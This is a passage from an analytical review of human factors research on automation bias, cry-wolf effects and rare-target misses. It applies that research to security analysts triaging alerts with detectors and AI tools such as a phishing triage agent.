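The more of a task a system takes over, the worse people seem to perform when it fails. Wickens compares automation to a tree that falls harder the taller it is. His main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis, written with Onnasch, Manzey and Li, of experiments that varied how much of the work the automation did. With more automation, people performed better while it worked and worse when it failed.

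In an experiment with a simulated robotic arm, participants steered by hand, followed a guidance line on the screen, or let an autopilot follow that line. After several hours of practice and six trouble-free runs, the system used wrong coordinates that directed the arm into a table. Autopilot users had performed best in routine runs but coped worst with the failure. The guidance line improved on manual control and did little harm when it was wrong.

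Wickens suggests that people using highly automated systems lose track of what those systems are doing. The meta-analysis found this loss, but he calls the effect weak and notes that a correlation does not establish the cause.

Results also vary between individual studies. In the first space-capsule experiment, the aid only named the cause for one group, also listed the necessary actions for a second, and carried out those actions for a third once the participant approved. The shares who followed the wrong diagnosis were 43%, 50% and 36%, with no clear trend. But each group had only 14 people, so one person changed the result by seven percentage points, and the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. In an earlier study by Lorenz and colleagues, people with the most automated aid even spent more time checking it. That aid acted on its own unless the operator vetoed it within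 a fixed period, so those participants had nothing to gain from approving quickly.

The meta-analysis gives some reason to expect that SOC analysts will make fewer mistakes when their tool highlights suspicious records than when it recommends closing the alert. Its average result is a better guide to this than any one small experiment, but none of the experiments described here tested triage tools.

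### Losing the skill to take over

Operators can also mishandle a failure because they have lost the skills to deal with it, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". Designers automate most of a job and leave the operator with the tiring work of monitoring and whatever tasks they could not automate. The operator no longer practises the skills involved but still needs them in rare, critical situations. Automation can therefore increase the need for training, which many people expect it to reduce.

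A person who has lost the skill to interpret evidence may distrust the automation and study all the evidence without understanding it, so more checking would not help. *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots' Performance*, a 2014 Inside Science article, reports that pilots who rely too much on automation can lose the critical thinking they need in unexpected situations.

To test whether participants had lost skill, Manzey and colleagues removed the aid in the last block of their experiment. Participants who had done the repair work themselves had become better at keeping the oxygen level within its limits since the first block, while those whose aid had done it for them had become slightly worse. No group had become worse at diagnosing faults, probably because everyone had kept practising diagnosis by checking the aid's suggestions, whereas only some had practised controlling the system by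 hand.

Analysts could lose skills in a similar way. An analyst who reads only a tool's summaries may never learn what an administrator's normal night of work looks like in the raw logs, so they would have trouble recognising an unusual one.

### Experience, warnings and a second person

The 2010 review found complacency and automation bias in both novices and experts, and concluded that practice alone does not overcome complacency. Studies of professionals have had mixed results on how experience changes the risk. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found that wrong recommendations from a support system made radiologists at every experience level read mammograms less accurately, and that less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow the system. Mosier's group, however, found experienced pilots more susceptible to omission errors.

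These results may be compatible. Knowledge of the job helps someone recognise bad advice, but a long career with equipment that rarely fails also gives the learning loop more time to build trust. A senior analyst who has used the same detector for five years has both the knowledge and the long exposure, so a SOC shouldn't assume that seniority protects against over-trust.

Skitka tested whether adding a second person guards against over-trusting the aid, using 144 students, 48 of whom worked alone and 96 in pairs. Both members of a pair were responsible for monitoring the instruments. One also steered and pressed the buttons, while the other solved multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. Pairs were no better than individuals at noticing events that the aid had failed to announce or at rejecting its wrong directives. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also report in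 a journal article on the comparison that teams and individuals were equally likely to make both errors.

On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or 31%. If two people each missed 31% of events independently, both would miss the same event about 10% of the time, so pairs would have missed about 0.6 of the six. The experiment had enough participants to detect an improvement of that size, though not necessarily a small one. The two members of a pair evidently did not act as independent checks. Both received the same announcements from the same aid, and each could leave the monitoring to the other. The multiplication problems also matter because they gave the second person a competing task. The result suggests that two busy analysts who see the same verdict may not check it independently, but it doesn't show that a person whose only duty is checking would be useless.

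Warnings had a limited effect in the same experiment. Students who were told they could check the aid's directives followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong ones, and students who were told they must check followed 3.31. A third group, who were told to check and also told about omission and commission errors, followed 2.59, and only this group did significantly better. Adding the word "Verify" to every directive made no difference.

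None of the instructions reduced omission errors. A likely reason is that nothing reminds people of the warning when the aid misses an event, as a wrong directive might. To catch missed events, they would have to monitor the instruments constantly themselves, which is the effort the aid had saved them.

### From cockpits to security work

Checking was easier in the simulations than it is in a SOC. Skitka's students could see the correct readings and knew that the instruments were always accurate. Analysts often have to search several systems for evidence, which may be incomplete or ambiguous. The extra effort should make them check less. More of their mistakes will also come from poor evidence, so an analyst's miss is weaker proof of automation bias than a student's.

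Participants in the space-capsule experiment also got quick feedback. After a wrong repair order, the warning light stayed red until they ordered the right one. An analyst who wrongly closes an alert gets no equivalent signal and may learn of the mistake months later or never. The laboratory aids also failed within minutes or hours, whereas a triage tool that is wrong in one of 5,000 benign verdicts can seem perfect to an analyst for weeks. For both reasons, the loop can probably go further in security work than it did in the laboratory.

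Other differences work in the opposite direction. The students took part for course credit or €70, had a few hours of training and faced no consequences if the simulated crew ran out of oxygen. Analysts know their systems better and have more at stake.

The experiments also don't reflect much of an analyst's work, because the aids in them were nearly always right when they gave advice. An analyst is unlikely to become complacent about a detector's alerts when only 2% of them are real. Learning to over-trust a tool requires output that almost always appears correct, which in a SOC means a triage tool's benign verdicts and the absence of alerts from a detector.

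## How false alarms and rare attacks affect analysts

When almost all of a detector's alerts are false, analysts learn to doubt them. This protects analysts from over-trusting the alerts, but it can also make them slow to act on the real ones. People also tend to miss things they seldom see, so analysts would have trouble spotting rare attacks even without a detector. Either problem can lead an analyst to close a real alert, and neither is automation bias.

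### Responding less to alarms that are usually false

After several false fire alarms, people stop hurrying out of the building. Researchers call this loss of credibility the cry-wolf effect, and the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz examined it in his 1984 book *Cry Wolf*.

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, measured the effect in 138 students who heard and saw cockpit-style alarms while doing a demanding manual task. The alarms were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, so they responded to roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The other 10% responded to all of the alarms or to none.

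This habit, called probability matching, is a poor strategy for someone who has no information beyond the alarm. If 75% of alarms are true, a person who responds to a random 75% of them makes the right choice 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25), while a person who responds to every alarm is right 75% of the time. Matching also doesn't account for the harm a missed alarm could cause. If ignoring a real alarm could be disastrous, it may be worth responding every time, even when only one alarm in four is true.

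At Axelsson's hypothetical site, about 2% of the 1,020 daily alerts are real, so an analyst who investigated the same share of alerts would look at about 20 a day. Picking those 20 at random would catch, on average, 0.4 of the 19.8 real ones. Analysts can do better than chance because they can read an alert before deciding how seriously to take it. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023) summarises later experiments in which people checked alarms more often when they knew the system was unreliable. People who lacked the information to check tended to obey all the alarms or ignore them all.

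Checking takes time, and Layman and Roden cite *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) as evidence that people respond more slowly to unreliable alarms. In a security operations centre, the cry-wolf effect may therefore appear as a delayed response or a hurried check, which is harder to notice than an ignored alert.

### Missing what seldom appears

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent pictures. When half of the displays contained a tool, participants missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30% and were quicker to decide that a display contained no tool. Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect.

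Some of these misses are slips. When "no" is nearly always the right answer, people get used to pressing that key and sometimes press it too soon. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that participants caught many of these errors themselves when they could correct their last response. In harder searches, such as those of X-ray images of luggage, misses of rare targets have been harder to reduce.

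The rest of the effect seems to come mainly from a stricter criterion for reporting a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People were much more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, with an average criterion shift of 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so selective publication may have inflated that average.

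A stricter criterion makes sense for anyone who wants to be right as often as possible. Suppose an analyst judges events on the same scale as the detector described earlier, on which harmless events average 40, malicious ones average 70, and both have a standard deviation of 10. The best threshold is

55 + (10/3) × ln(R / C)

where R is the number of harmless events for each malicious one, and C is how many times worse a miss is than a false positive.

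| Malicious events | A miss is worse by a factor of | Best threshold | Malicious events missed | Harmless events flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 55 | 7% | 7% |
| 1% | 1 | 70 | 51% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 99 | 55 | 7% | 7% |

The analyst's d′ is 3 in every row. If malicious events are rare and all mistakes count equally, the analyst makes the fewest mistakes by missing half of the attacks. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false positive, the analyst should keep the original threshold and accept hundreds of extra false positives. A habit of minimizing the number of mistakes therefore does harm in security, where a miss is much worse than a false positive.

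Experts at work show a similar pattern. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital screening service's ordinary work over nine months. About 1% of the images that the service's 14 radiologists read in that period came from patients with cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers that the service had missed were found by all six.

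The settings differed in more than the rarity of cancer, because the radiologists knew that the laboratory session was a study. Evans and colleagues reasonably argue that the radiologists should have been more motivated when the patients appeared to be real. The false positive rate was also lower in normal work, at 20% against 27%, though the difference could be due to chance. Taken at face value, the figures imply a d′ of about 1.4 in normal work and 1.8 in the laboratory, so a stricter criterion may not explain all the extra misses.

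People may miss a particular kind of target more often when that kind is rare, as well as when targets are rare overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game whose players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players had less practice with the rarest items, which may account for part of the gap. An analyst who deals with phishing every day but sees a stolen administrator account once a year could similarly be more likely to miss the stolen account.

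Laboratory results may exaggerate the problem for analysts. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift toward answering "no" in experiments where participants were told after every image whether they were right. Those participants repeatedly learned that "no" was correct, whereas an analyst who closes an alert seldom hears anything more about it. In some classification tasks without feedback, people instead start to count more ambiguous cases as targets. The size of the low-prevalence effect in visual search is therefore a poor guide to how many attacks a SOC will miss.

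### Rare attacks in an inbox

*Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) tested the effect with simulated office email. Thirty participants each worked through 300 messages at their own pace, deciding which were attacks. The attacks, which included phishing and malicious attachments, made up 20%, 5% or 1% of the messages, depending on the participant's group (60, 15 or 3 attacks per person). Participants had first practised on 20 messages, half of them attacks, and had to identify at least 80% of those attacks to continue.

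*An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance*, Roden's 2019 master's thesis, compared three groups that faced different attack rates. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed in the group with a 1% attack rate. Across the three groups, accuracy fell roughly in line with the logarithm of the attack rate, so each halving of the rate lowered accuracy by about the same amount. The 1% group was also the slowest, so haste is unlikely to explain its misses.

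The experiment is good evidence that people miss more attacks when attacks are rare, but weaker evidence for the exact curve. If the groups were equal in size, the whole 1% group received 30 attacks, and one missed email changed a participant's detection rate by a third. Many curves would also pass close to the three data points.

When automation removes most attacks, the remaining ones become rarer and people become more likely to miss them, which Sawyer and Hancock call a "prevalence paradox". This is not a reason to remove the automation, because people can still miss fewer attacks in total. Suppose that 1,000 of 2,000 messages are attacks and that people miss 7% of them, or 70, as they did in Wolfe's experiment when half of the items were targets. A filter that blocks 990 of the attacks leaves ten among 1,010 messages, or about 1%. People may now miss 30% of those ten, but that is only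 three attacks. It would be wrong, though, to assume that people still catch 93% of the attacks that the filter lets through.

An intrusion detector passes suspicious events to people instead of blocking them, which makes attacks more common among the alerts and rarer among the remaining records. At Axelsson's site, 0.002% of all records are malicious, compared with about 2% of alerts, so attacks are much easier to find in the alert queue than in the logs. Among the records that raise no alert, about one in five million is malicious. An analyst who searches those records for a missed intrusion is looking for something far rarer than any target in these experiments.

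### An experiment with intrusion alerts

Layman and Roden tested how false alarms affect people who triage intrusion alerts. Participants played a junior analyst who had to escalate or dismiss alerts about "impossible travel", where one account logs in from two distant cities in less time than it takes to travel between them. Each alert listed details such as failed logins, the type of internet provider, and how likely it was that the user had connected through a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a login appear to come from somewhere else. Participants could consult a playbook with travel times and advice.

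Each participant judged 50 alerts, plus two more included as attention checks. Of the 50 alerts, 25 (50%) were false for one group and 43 (86%) were false for the other; the rest were real. The researchers did not tell participants these figures or whether their decisions were right. They analysed results from 51 people, 25 in the 50% group and 26 in the 86% group.

| Median result | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
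|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of real alerts escalated) | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Precision (share of escalated alerts that were real) | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Overall correctness (share of all decisions that were right) | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Time for the whole task | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The differences in precision and time were statistically significant, but the difference in sensitivity was not. Layman and Roden suggest that the 50% group had learnt to recognise false alarms better, or that the 86% group escalated doubtful alerts to be safe. One participant in the 86% group did report escalating many more alerts than seemed definitely necessary so that no threat would go unnoticed.

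Arithmetic explains most of the drop without any change in how people judged the alerts. On average, the 50% group escalated 78% of its real alerts, and 80% of its escalations were correct. Those averages imply that it also escalated about 19.5% of its false alarms. If the same people had made the same rates of error on the other group's alerts, the result would have been:

- real alerts escalated: 0.78 × 7 = 5.5
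- false alarms escalated: 0.195 × 43 = 8.4
- precision: 5.5 / (5.5 + 8.4) = 0.39

The 86% group's actual precision averaged 0.42, with a median of 0.33. An estimate based on the 50% group's overall correctness gives a higher rate of false escalations and a predicted precision of about 0.31. Either way, worse judgement explains little or none of the difference in precision between the groups. Fewer false alarms would still save senior analysts from many pointless investigations, but the experiment does not establish that junior analysts would get better at telling real alerts from false ones.

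Overall correctness hardly differed between the groups. However, someone who dismissed every alert would have scored 0.50 in the 50% group and 0.86 in the 86% group, ten points above that group's median. A SOC that rates analysts by their share of correct decisions could therefore rank someone who never finds an attack above colleagues who find most of them.

The lack of a significant difference in sensitivity is weak evidence that false alarms do no harm. The 86% group saw only seven real alerts, so each one an analyst missed lowered their sensitivity by 14 percentage points. The group's average sensitivity was lower than the 50% group's (0.69 against 0.78), though its median was slightly higher. Roden's thesis reports what appears to be the same experiment, with the same group sizes and average times, but counts only two of the 86% group's alerts as real. With that classification, the 86%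 group's average sensitivity was 0.98, against 0.84 for the 50% group. Which group had the higher average therefore depends on how the researchers classified a few alerts.

The 86% group's extra time is also doubtful. The published paper describes random assignment, but Roden reports that he accidentally put all 20 students of one class in the 50% group. Eleven volunteers from outside the two participating classes took 23.6 minutes on average, and most of them were in the 86% group. If all eleven were, the rest of that group averaged about 16 minutes, much closer to the 50% group's average of 14. More false alarms may well slow people down, as Getty and colleagues' work suggests, but this experiment can't separate that effect from the volunteers' greater patience.

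Most participants were students with little security knowledge. Only two had cyber security experience, and both were in the 50% group. Layman and Roden note that novices often do front-line triage, so the participants' inexperience matters less than it would in a study of senior analysts. A single session of less than an hour also cannot reproduce months of false alarms, when the cry-wolf effect would probably be strongest. Alert triage lets analysts revisit their decisions, but only four participants changed any answers, on ten alerts in total.

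### What people learn from frequent attacks

An earlier experiment by Dutt and colleagues (2012), which Layman and Roden summarise, varied the attack rate during training instead. In training, 52% of the alerts were attacks for one group and 12% for the other. Both groups then judged test alerts, 32% of which were attacks. This rate was midway between the training rates, so it was equally unfamiliar to both groups.

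People who had trained with frequent attacks caught more of the attacks in the test and also raised fewer false alarms. Being more willing to report attacks cannot explain both improvements, because it would have increased false alarms too. They must have become better at telling attacks from harmless activity, probably because they had seen more attacks.

Exposure to frequent targets can also work by changing the criterion. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven remedies for the low-prevalence effect. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more rare targets, but they also increased false alarms.

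Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found that trained screeners miss rare targets too. The screeners looked at five sets of X-rayed bags, and only the fourth set contained many weapons. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that they did better on that set and that the improvement carried over to the fifth, when weapons were rare again.

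Ordinary triage gives analysts little practice with real alerts and little feedback on their mistakes. If 2% of the alerts in a queue are real, a new analyst sees about 20 real ones in the first thousand, and may wrongly close some of those without ever finding out.

### Fewer false alarms and more trust in silence

Designers of warning systems often accept many false alarms to avoid a few misses. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) tested how each kind of error affects users. Thirty-two students did a tracking task while monitoring a simulated system with an automated aid. An aid prone to false alarms harmed their overall performance more than an aid prone to misses did.

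The aid's misses seemed to affect only reliance, so students trusted its silence less but kept responding to its alarms. False alarms affected both reliance and compliance. People's trust in a system's alarms is thus not entirely separate from their trust in its silence, and a tool that keeps raising false alarms may lose credibility as a whole.

This suggests that the reverse can happen when a SOC reduces false alarms. Analysts who find that most alerts are now real may conclude that the detector has improved and trust it more when it raises no alert. That trust is justified if the SOC made the detector better at distinguishing attacks from benign activity, but not if it only raised the alert threshold.

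At Axelsson's site, for example, raising the threshold increases the share of alerts that are real from 2% to 64%, but it also increases the number of missed malicious records from 0.2 to 2.5 a day. A record that triggers no alert is then about 12 times more likely to be malicious. Analysts see the improvement in alerts every day, but they don't see the extra misses unless someone discovers the intrusion by other means. A suppression rule that is too broad has the same effect for the activity it covers.

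The evidence that this happens to analysts is indirect. Dixon and colleagues compared different kinds of unreliable aid and did not follow people whose aid had become quieter. Their participants were students in a simulation, where misses are easier to discover than on a network. In another laboratory monitoring task, people whose alarm system missed the most events put more effort into watching for themselves and did worse on a competing task, though they still detected more than people without alarms. They could adjust because they had some way to learn about the misses. Participants in the security experiments by Sawyer and Hancock and by Layman and Roden judged only the messages or alerts they were shown, so neither experiment measured how often people search for attacks that raised no alert.

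Keeping false alarms as a defence against over-trust would be a bad policy in any case. People can mistrust a tool and still rely on it too much, as Alberdi and colleagues' screening specialists did, and false alarms take time that analysts need to search the logs. At ten minutes per alert, the higher threshold at Axelsson's site would save analysts about 165 hours a day. It would also miss more activity, some of which analysts might find if they spent part of the saved time searching records that raised no alert, but nobody would be looking for it if the organisation cut its staff instead.

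## Experiments and interviews with security analysts using AI

In Skitka's and Manzey's experiments, students over-trusted aids that were nearly always right, but the tasks were unrelated to security. Layman and Roden's participants judged security alerts without a verdict from a tool. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes a trial that can show whether professional analysts miss more attacks when a triage tool labels them harmless, which the other experiments cannot.

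### A trial with planted mistakes

Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent examines emails that employees have reported as possible phishing. It labels each one malicious or not malicious and adds a short explanation. Bono, who works for Microsoft, recruited 167 security analysts from outside the company and divided them at random into three groups:

- The control group (52 analysts) saw emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
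- The aided group (56) saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, with the emails it had flagged as malicious first.
- The blind group (59) saw emails in the same order as the aided group but without verdicts, and did not know that software had arranged them.

Each analyst judged 25 emails, drawn from 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. They could examine screenshots, the text, a list of links and the attachments. They earned four points for correctly identifying a malicious email and one for correctly identifying a harmless one. Analysts who completed the task in good faith received $35 to $85, depending on their points and speed.

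The agent had judged all 93 emails correctly, so Bono planted errors to test whether analysts would trust it too much. He changed its verdict on ten of the 11 malicious emails to benign and gave each an explanation that suited a harmless email of the same type. For instance, a fake Microsoft 365 message got the explanation for a genuine one. He also changed the verdict on five harmless emails to malicious.

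Every queue contained one planted error of each kind, along with four malicious and 19 harmless emails with correct verdicts. Bono told the aided group that about 80% of the agent's malicious verdicts and 95% of its benign verdicts were correct, and both figures were exact for the queue.

| Email | Agent's verdict | Analyst's answer | Aided group | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | Malicious | 88% | 82% |
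| Harmless | Benign | Harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless | Malicious (planted) | Malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious | Benign (planted) | Harmless | 46% | 17% |

The control group judged the same emails without seeing the agent's verdicts. The last row shows over-trust most clearly. About 26 of the 56 aided analysts missed the malicious email that the agent had labelled harmless, compared with about 9 of the 52 in the control group. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, but because the groups were small, its true size could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 46 percentage points.

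Bono concludes that analysts did not rubber-stamp the agent's malicious verdicts, since the difference on the planted ones was only six points and not statistically significant. That evidence is weaker than it sounds. Each analyst saw just one such verdict, and the results are compatible with anything from a 13-point reduction in errors to a 25-point increase. Better support comes from the time analysts spent. The aided group took 2.8 minutes over each malicious email, against 1.9 minutes in the control group. (The paper labels these times as seconds, but they match its session totals only as minutes.)

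Analysts may treat the two verdicts differently because a malicious verdict gives them something specific to look for, such as a suspicious link, while a benign one does not. In Skitka's written scenarios, students tended to favour whichever source recommended taking action, but in this trial the benign verdict, which called for no action, had the larger measured effect.

### The same ability with a stricter criterion

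Among the 20 emails that the agent called harmless, aided analysts caught fewer malicious ones but also wrongly accused fewer harmless ones. Either they had become worse at telling the two apart, or they needed more evidence before calling an email malicious. Bono does not calculate d′ or the criterion, but both follow from his percentages if the evidence in harmless and malicious emails follows bell curves of equal width:

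d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false positive rate)

criterion = −[z(hit rate) + z(false positive rate)] / 2

Here z converts a percentage into standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A criterion of 0 lies midway between the average harmless email and the average malicious one. A negative criterion means the analyst is quick to call emails malicious.

| Emails the agent called harmless | Control group | Aided group |
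|---|---|---|
| Malicious emails caught | 83% | 54% |
| Harmless emails called malicious | 35% | 14% |
| d′ | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Criterion | −0.3 | +0.5 |

The two groups were about equally good at telling malicious from harmless emails, but the aided group required much more evidence. The agent had given all 20 emails the same verdict, so it could not help anyone tell them apart. Caruso and colleagues found a similar pattern when targets became rare. The small difference in d′, which measures the ability to tell the emails apart, could easily be due to chance, but with one malicious email per analyst, the trial could also have missed a moderate loss of that ability.

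Whether the aided group was too trusting depends on how bad a miss is. On this scale,

best criterion = ln(R / C) / d′

where R is again the number of harmless emails per malicious one and C the relative cost of a miss. The emails with benign verdicts had an R of 19, which matches the 5% error rate that Bono stated. With the control group's d′, the formula gives:

- about +1.2 under the trial's points, where a miss cost four times as much as a false positive
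- about −1.2 if a miss costs 100 times as much

By the trial's own scoring, the aided analysts at +0.5 trusted the benign verdicts too little. Accepting all 20 verdicts without opening the emails would have earned 19 points. The aided group earned about 18.5 points on these emails and the control group about 15.7, and the time both groups spent on them also reduced their pay.

A criterion of +0.5 would be about right if a miss were 11 times as bad as a false positive. If a miss were 100 times as bad, the aided analysts would have been far too trusting, and even the control group would not have been suspicious enough. The extra misses show that using the agent changed people's decisions, but they count as automation bias only if misses are harmful enough that the analysts should have resisted the change. Misses probably are that harmful in most security work, but the trial paid analysts as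 if they were not.

### Other explanations for the extra misses

The aided and control groups differed in the order of their emails as well as in whether they saw the agent's verdicts. The aided group saw the five flagged emails first, then 20 emails of which only one, the planted miss, was malicious. In the control group's queue, one email in five was malicious throughout. People miss more targets when targets are rare, so the order alone could have made the aided analysts less willing to call an email malicious.

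The blind group saw the same order without the verdicts, so its miss rate could have settled this. If its analysts missed about 17% of the planted emails, the verdicts and explanations would be responsible for the gap, while a miss rate near 46% would suggest that the order was. Bono set out to compare the aided group with both other groups, but he reports no miss rate for the blind group and uses that group only to divide up the productivity gain.

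The order probably does not explain the whole gap. Wolfe's experiment made targets 50 times rarer, yet misses rose by 23 points, compared with 29 here. The tasks differ too much for this comparison to settle the question, so the safest conclusion is that the verdicts, explanations, stated accuracy and order together caused more misses.

The planted misses also differ from real ones. The agent had classified those ten emails correctly, and unaided analysts caught 83% of them. Emails the agent really misses are probably harder, and people may miss them too. If unaided analysts would catch only half of the agent's real misses, a benign verdict could turn fewer correct decisions into wrong ones. The result also depends heavily on the particular ten emails Bono used, each of which only five or six aided analysts would have seen on average.

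Other features of the trial could make over-trust look smaller than it is in a SOC. Bono told analysts the agent's error rate, so they did not have to estimate it from a record that leaves out undiscovered errors. They also worked for less than an hour on average, whereas analysts in a SOC may check less after months of correct verdicts.

Bono's employer, Microsoft, has a commercial interest in the results, but he had no obvious motive to exaggerate how often analysts missed attacks when using its product, so that finding is fairly credible. His recommendation that people should not review benign verdicts at all calls for more caution, since the product already closes those emails without human review. Bono also excluded 13 responses that scored below 40%, three of them from the aided group, and says this did not affect the qualitative results.

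### Should people skip emails that the agent calls harmless?

Bono argues that reviewing emails the agent judged benign takes time and achieves little, because analysts usually agree with the agent. He calculates that analysts who review only flagged emails find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. Skipping the emails judged benign accounts for 83% of this gain, and the agent's verdicts and explanations account for the other 17%.

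The agent speeds up detection because only about 12% of the reported emails were malicious. An unaided analyst reads about eight emails to reach a malicious one, while the agent puts it at the top of the queue. The gain is smaller when attacks are more common or the agent makes mistakes. If 20% of emails are malicious and the agent has 80% precision (the share of its malicious verdicts that are correct) and 80% recall (the share of malicious emails it flags), analysts find 3.1 times as many malicious emails per minute as they would without it.

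The figure of 6.5 assumes that the agent is always right, as it was on the 93 emails. Only 11 of those were malicious, and an agent that catches 80% of attacks would still catch all 11 about 9% of the time. Bono reports that Microsoft measured both precision and recall at close to 80% on larger samples. At that accuracy, the gain is about fivefold if 12% of emails are malicious.

Analysts can find more attacks per minute but fewer in total, because the per-minute rate doesn't count the attacks that the agent closes. With a perfect agent, analysts who reviewed only flagged emails caught 88% of malicious emails, against 79% for the control group. With an agent at 80% recall, they caught 70%. After adjusting for experience, Bono estimates this drop from the control group at four percentage points, finds it not statistically significant, and concludes that the productivity gain involves no loss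 of protection.

Bono's trial was too small to answer one of its research questions, whether recall would stay within three points of the manual figure. Judging by the reported p-value of 0.497, the true effect on recall could plausibly be anything from a loss of about 16 points to a gain of about 8.

Suppose that employees report 1,000 emails in a week, 118 of them malicious, and that the agent has 80% precision and recall. The table below applies the trial's error rates and times to four policies to show what would be lost by skipping the review.

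| Policy | Malicious emails caught, of 118 | Harmless emails called malicious | Analyst hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent, people review everything | 97 | 312 | 39 |
| People review only flagged emails | 83 | 13 | 6 |
| People review everything and see all verdicts | 96 | 133 | 32 |
| People review everything, but see verdicts only on flagged emails | 103 | 313 | 41 |

(The first row would be 93 caught on Bono's overall figure for the control group, which is slightly lower than his breakdown by verdict implies.)

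Skipping review of the benign verdicts saves about 26 hours a week but misses 13 malicious emails that aided analysts would have caught. Finding each one takes about two hours of an analyst's time, or $125 at $60 an hour. Reviewing benign verdicts also produces 120 more false positives, and if each takes another ten minutes to resolve, the cost per malicious email found rises to about $220. By the cost rule, full review pays only if catching one of these emails prevents a loss of more than that on average.

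For mass phishing that most employees would recognise, it may well not. A message designed to steal an administrator's password could easily cost thousands of times as much. This favours reviewing some kinds of email and not others, rather than applying a single rule to all benign verdicts. The calculation probably overstates the benefit of human review. Only 2.7% of the benign verdicts in this example are wrong, compared with 5% in the trial, so reviewers would see malicious emails less often and might miss a larger share of them.

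Bono's point that analysts tend to agree with the agent is a weaker argument for skipping the review. They should agree with it most of the time, because most of its benign verdicts are right. The aided group still caught 54% of the wrong ones, which matters more than how often they agreed. The control group caught 83% without seeing the verdicts, so his results support hiding benign verdicts from reviewers as much as they support skipping the review. In the table, however, hiding the verdicts takes nine more hours than showing them and produces 180 more false positives, while catching seven more malicious emails.

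An organisation that never reviews benign verdicts also stops learning how often they are wrong. It then has to rely on the vendor's error rate, even if attackers change their methods or its own email differs from Microsoft's. It can avoid this by auditing a sample of closed emails. Bono makes a reasonable case against having people routinely review every benign verdict, but his results do not justify leaving all of them unchecked.

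### When people follow advice and when they ignore it

An AI assistant can also help people catch attacks they would miss on their own. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports a phishing experiment with 34 people and an intrusion detection experiment with 24. None of the intrusion group were professional analysts, though all had a background in computer science. Participants judged some cases alone and others while talking to an assistant built on a large language model, which was Llama 2 for the emails and GPT-4 for the network traffic records.

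| | Person alone | Assistant alone | Person with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails caught | 91% | 100% | 94% |
| Share of phishing calls that were right | 73% | 60% | 77% |
| Intrusions caught | 59% | 50% | 75% |
| Share of intrusion calls that were right | 73% | 100% | 78% |

People working with the assistant caught more intrusions than people or the assistant did alone. Practice may explain some of this, because everyone in the intrusion experiment worked alone first. Each person judged only two traffic samples alone and two with help, so the percentages are imprecise. Gains were smaller in the phishing experiment, which varied the order.

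Across both experiments, participants changed a wrong answer to a right one on the assistant's advice in 28 cases. In eight cases they gave up a right answer because the assistant was wrong, and in 14 they kept a wrong answer although the assistant was right. The assistant was wrong only 9% of the time in the phishing experiment and 13% in the intrusion experiment, so participants had far fewer chances to follow bad advice than to reject good advice, and the raw counts do not measure which mistake they were more prone to.

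The assistant's wording also affected whether people followed its answers. In the phishing experiment, the odds that they did were nearly five times as high for a definite answer as for a hedged one. Tariq and colleagues found that confident wording encouraged people to accept wrong answers as well as right ones. A confident tone is useful only if the assistant is right more often when it sounds confident. Both models are now old, and newer ones may differ in how well their confidence matches their accuracy.

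In *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* (Van Gerwen, Papotti and colleagues, 2026), master's students tended to disagree with recommendations labelled as coming from AI. The researchers gave 57 students eight reports from the Dutch National Cyber Security Center and varied whether each report's final recommendation appeared to come from a human expert or an AI algorithm. Students with more security expertise were more likely to agree with the recommendations, while expertise in machine learning made no difference.

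This is consistent with the phishing trial, in which Bono told analysts that 95% of the agent's benign verdicts were correct, giving them a good reason to trust those verdicts whatever they thought of AI in general. The Dutch experiment is evidence against the idea that analysts over-trust a tool merely because it is labelled as AI. However, it measured agreement rather than errors, so it does not show whether the students were right to be more sceptical of AI.

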